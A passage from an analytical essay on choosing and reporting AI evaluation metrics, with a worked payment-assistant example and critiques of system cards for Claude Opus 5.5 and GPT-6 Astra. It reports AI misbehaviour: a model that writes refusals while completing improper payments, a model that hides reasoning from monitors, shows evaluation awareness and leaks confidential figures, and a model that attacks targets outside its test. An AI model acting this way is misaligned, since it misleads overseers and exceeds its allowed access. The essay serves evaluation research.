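| Other requirement | Complete at least 80% of 400 legitimate payments |
| Secondary metrics | Improper transfer calls and refusals |
| Cases and settings | Both versions received the same requests once each, with the same instructions, tools and payment software |
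| Scoring of payments | Two members of staff checked every payment without knowing which version had made it |
| Scoring of refusals | A language model labelled the replies. In 100 hand-checked replies from each version, it missed 2 refusals and wrongly counted 1 for version 4, and missed 1 and wrongly counted 3 for version 5 |
| Missing runs | The replica crashed before the assistant acted in 9 runs of version 4 and 11 of version 5, and the company repeated these. It crashed after a transfer call in 4 runs of version 5, which the results count as no payment |
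| Changes to the plan | On 10 March, before anyone had seen results by version, the company extended its rule on split payments to those sent on different days. This added one payment to each version's total |

| Result | Version 4 | Version 5 | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improper payments completed | 19 of 773 (2.5%) | 21 of 773 (2.7%) | +0.3 (−0.8 to +1.3) |
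| Improper transfer calls | 155 of 773 (20%) | 193 of 773 (25%) | +4.9 (+1.7 to +8.1) |
| Refusals | 541 of 773 (70%) | 696 of 773 (90%) | +20.1 (+16.6 to +23.5) |
| Legitimate payments completed | 352 of 400 (88%) | 340 of 400 (85%) | −3.0 (−6.1 to +0.1) |

Both versions made an improper payment on 12 of the requests, only version 4 did on 7, and only version 5 did on 9. The last table shows how refusals and improper payments overlapped.

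| | Payment completed | No payment completed |
|---|---|---|
| Version 4 refused | 4 | 537 |
| Version 4 did not refuse | 15 | 217 |
| Version 5 refused | 14 | 682 |
| Version 5 did not refuse | 7 | 70 |

The company's conclusion could read:

> Version 5 failed because it made 21 improper payments, and the limit was 3. It refuses more often than version 4 but makes more improper transfer calls. We detected no fall in improper payments, and the interval excludes a fall of more than 0.8 percentage points. We needed a fall of about 1.5 points to reach our 1% limit. We tested single requests in English, so the result doesn't cover long conversations.

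Staff who monitored version 5 only by reading its replies would miss two thirds of its improper payments, because it wrote a refusal alongside 14 of the 21. Version 4 did so for 4 of its 19.

### What current standards ask for

Two medical guidelines from 2024 cover the use of proxies, SPIRIT-Surrogate for trial protocols and CONSORT-Surrogate for reports of finished trials. They ask researchers to state that the primary outcome is a surrogate, name the outcome it replaces, justify the choice and give evidence that the surrogate is valid for the treatment being tested. Both are voluntary, though a journal can require them for publication. AI developers could adopt the same rules almost unchanged. The payment company, for instance, would have to state that its refusal rate stands in for improper payments and cite evidence that the two change together.

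In January 2026, NIST released an initial draft of its guidance on AI benchmarks, AI 800-2, and invited comments until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. The draft has sections on setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST also asked when automated benchmarks are more or less useful than other evaluations. The answers would help evaluators decide when a benchmark is an adequate proxy.

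A best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government bodies that evaluate AI, doesn't cover the interpretation of results, tests of safeguards (including refusal tests) or evaluations of agents, although it notes that many of its practices apply to agents too. Evaluators therefore need other guidance for models that refuse a request in words but then carry it out.

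STREAM, a voluntary standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. Developers who follow it connect each test to a specific threat, explain the scoring, report uncertainty, compare the model with people and say how the results led to their conclusions. To connect a test to a threat, they have to say what their proxy stands for. But a developer could do all of this with a single metric, leaving readers no way to detect divergence.

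The EU's AI Act is the only binding set of rules among those compared here. It requires developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, but it doesn't prescribe a metric. Developers can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. The Code's safety chapter calls for evaluations with internal validity (the result is sound for the test itself), external validity (the result carries over to real use) and reproducibility. Developers send their full reports to the EU's AI Office and publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so outside readers may never see the metrics.

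### Claude Opus 5.5

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports several pairs of metrics. Of the models tested on computer security tasks, Opus 5.5 had the highest rate of helping with harmless and dual-use requests (those that could serve attack or defence) and the lowest rate of refusing malicious ones.

A model that helped with nearly everything would produce both results, and so would one that could tell malicious requests from legitimate ones but leaned slightly towards helping. The summary gives the rankings without the rates, so readers can't tell which explanation is right. Testing on matched pairs of malicious and legitimate requests would show whether the model had become better at telling them apart. Anthropic notes that it ran these tests without the additional safeguards it uses in production, which may stop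 some of the malicious requests.

In ordinary conversation, Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests, but it gave harmless responses slightly less often than Opus 5, mainly because of requests about illegal substances. In longer conversations, it did better on biological weapons and worse on surveillance and influence operations.

Anthropic says it has temporarily set a wider safety margin against jailbreaks, accepting that its classifiers will block more legitimate requests while it works to reduce those errors.

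Anthropic's public announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), is more selective. Its short safety summary says that the model achieved the best scores to date on an automated test of its behaviour, is less likely to exceed its limits, and is more resistant than Opus 5 to *prompt injection*, instructions that an attacker hides in the data a model reads. The summary acknowledges that limits remain and refers readers to the system card. Opus 5.5 matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test the card reports, but the card also warns that the model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

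The announcement also mentions outside testing by METR just before the behavioural test. METR (2026) mainly studied whether Opus 5.5 could greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic, and did not attempt to assess the model's alignment in its summary. Its work therefore does not confirm the behavioural result, although a reader might assume it does. METR also disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

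### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but less *monitorable*, meaning that a monitor is less able to detect its misbehaviour. The findings are connected because OpenAI used a monitor to measure part of the improvement in alignment.

OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had each model redo the last turn with simulated tools. A monitor graded each model's behaviour from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. According to OpenAI's system card, the company determined misalignment by judging the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

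| Metric | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks flagged at grade 3 or above | 73 (0.135%) | 34 (0.063%) |
| Tasks flagged at grade 1 or 2 | 19.46% | 13.62% |
| Tasks in which the reasoning showed awareness of a test | 2.8% | 9.6% |
| Success at controlling its written reasoning when told to (750 to 1,250 tokens) | 16.1% | 60.9% |

Serious flags fell by 53%, from 73 for Sol to 34 for Astra. If the tasks are independent, the 95% interval for the fall is roughly 30% to 69%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. It is harder to rule out that the monitor caught a smaller share of Astra's serious cases. For example, if it caught 80% of Sol's but only 37% of Astra's, each model would have had about 91 serious cases, and behaviour would not have improved.

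Some evidence points against such a large loss. OpenAI reports that highly destructive actions are usually visible to a monitor that has no access to the chain of thought, and that action-only monitors do better on Astra than on Sol. Astra also caused fewer unintended outcomes in the simulated workplace. The improvement on coding tasks is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. Estimating it would require knowing the share of each model's serious cases that the monitor catches on tasks like these.

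The improvement also may not extend to other settings. The UK's AI Security Institute placed Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests where it happened to have internet access. Astra attacked targets outside the test in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

OpenAI checked whether evaluation awareness explained the fall in flags. Among tasks where neither model's reasoning showed signs of awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this check can exclude only the runs in which a model wrote that it suspected it was being evaluated, and Astra often writes down less of its reasoning than Sol.

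The overview's explanation of the monitorability findings is incomplete. It says that they come largely from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often overall. The system card also reports lower monitorability when nobody had told Astra to hide anything, mostly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning that left out the evidence a monitor needed.

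The card is better at explaining some individual scores. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but a monitor that saw only their actions caught Astra more often. OpenAI examined the transcripts and found that Astra had hidden the figures less skilfully, so its higher score did not mean that it was more honest.

The overview leaves out information that a reader needs to interpret the fall in flags: the number of flags, the grades' dependence on the chain of thought, and evaluation awareness. The version of the overview in the system card does mention the limits that evaluation awareness imposes.

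### Long reports and selective quotation

Some people may object that more metrics make a report harder to read and give a company more favourable results to quote. Anthropic's announcement gives this objection some support, since its safety summary lists the improvements but omits the fall in refusals of malicious requests, which is reported in the card.

But a company that publishes only one metric can be just as selective by choosing which one to publish. Readers can compare Anthropic's announcement with its system card because the card includes the unfavourable results. OpenAI's overview, despite its omissions, lists the fall in monitorability among its main findings, so someone who reads only that page will learn about it.

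A second metric can also change what a stable score means. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* points out that the model's bias scores stayed close to zero, while accuracy on the questions that had an answer fell from 88% to 81% to 72% across recent versions. The bias scores alone wouldn't have revealed this decline. When Opus 4.8 got one of these questions wrong, it almost always said the answer couldn't be determined. Anthropic described this as harmless over-caution, which the critique considers a fair conclusion.

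A metric belongs in the main table only if a different result would change the decision or how readers interpret the primary metric. Other metrics can go in an appendix. It also helps to report each proxy in the same sentence as the measure closer to harm, as in "refusals rose from 70% to 90%, but improper payments did not fall", so that readers are less likely to quote the proxy result alone by accident.

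Evaluators sometimes have good reasons to withhold details. The Frontier Model Forum notes that openness helps outside experts judge whether an evaluation is valid. But it can spread dangerous information, help developers game a test or let the questions leak into training data. The Forum suggests publishing only some of the prompts. Counts, intervals and tables of overlap usually reveal much less than the prompts do, so evaluators can often publish them even when the whole test has to stay secret.
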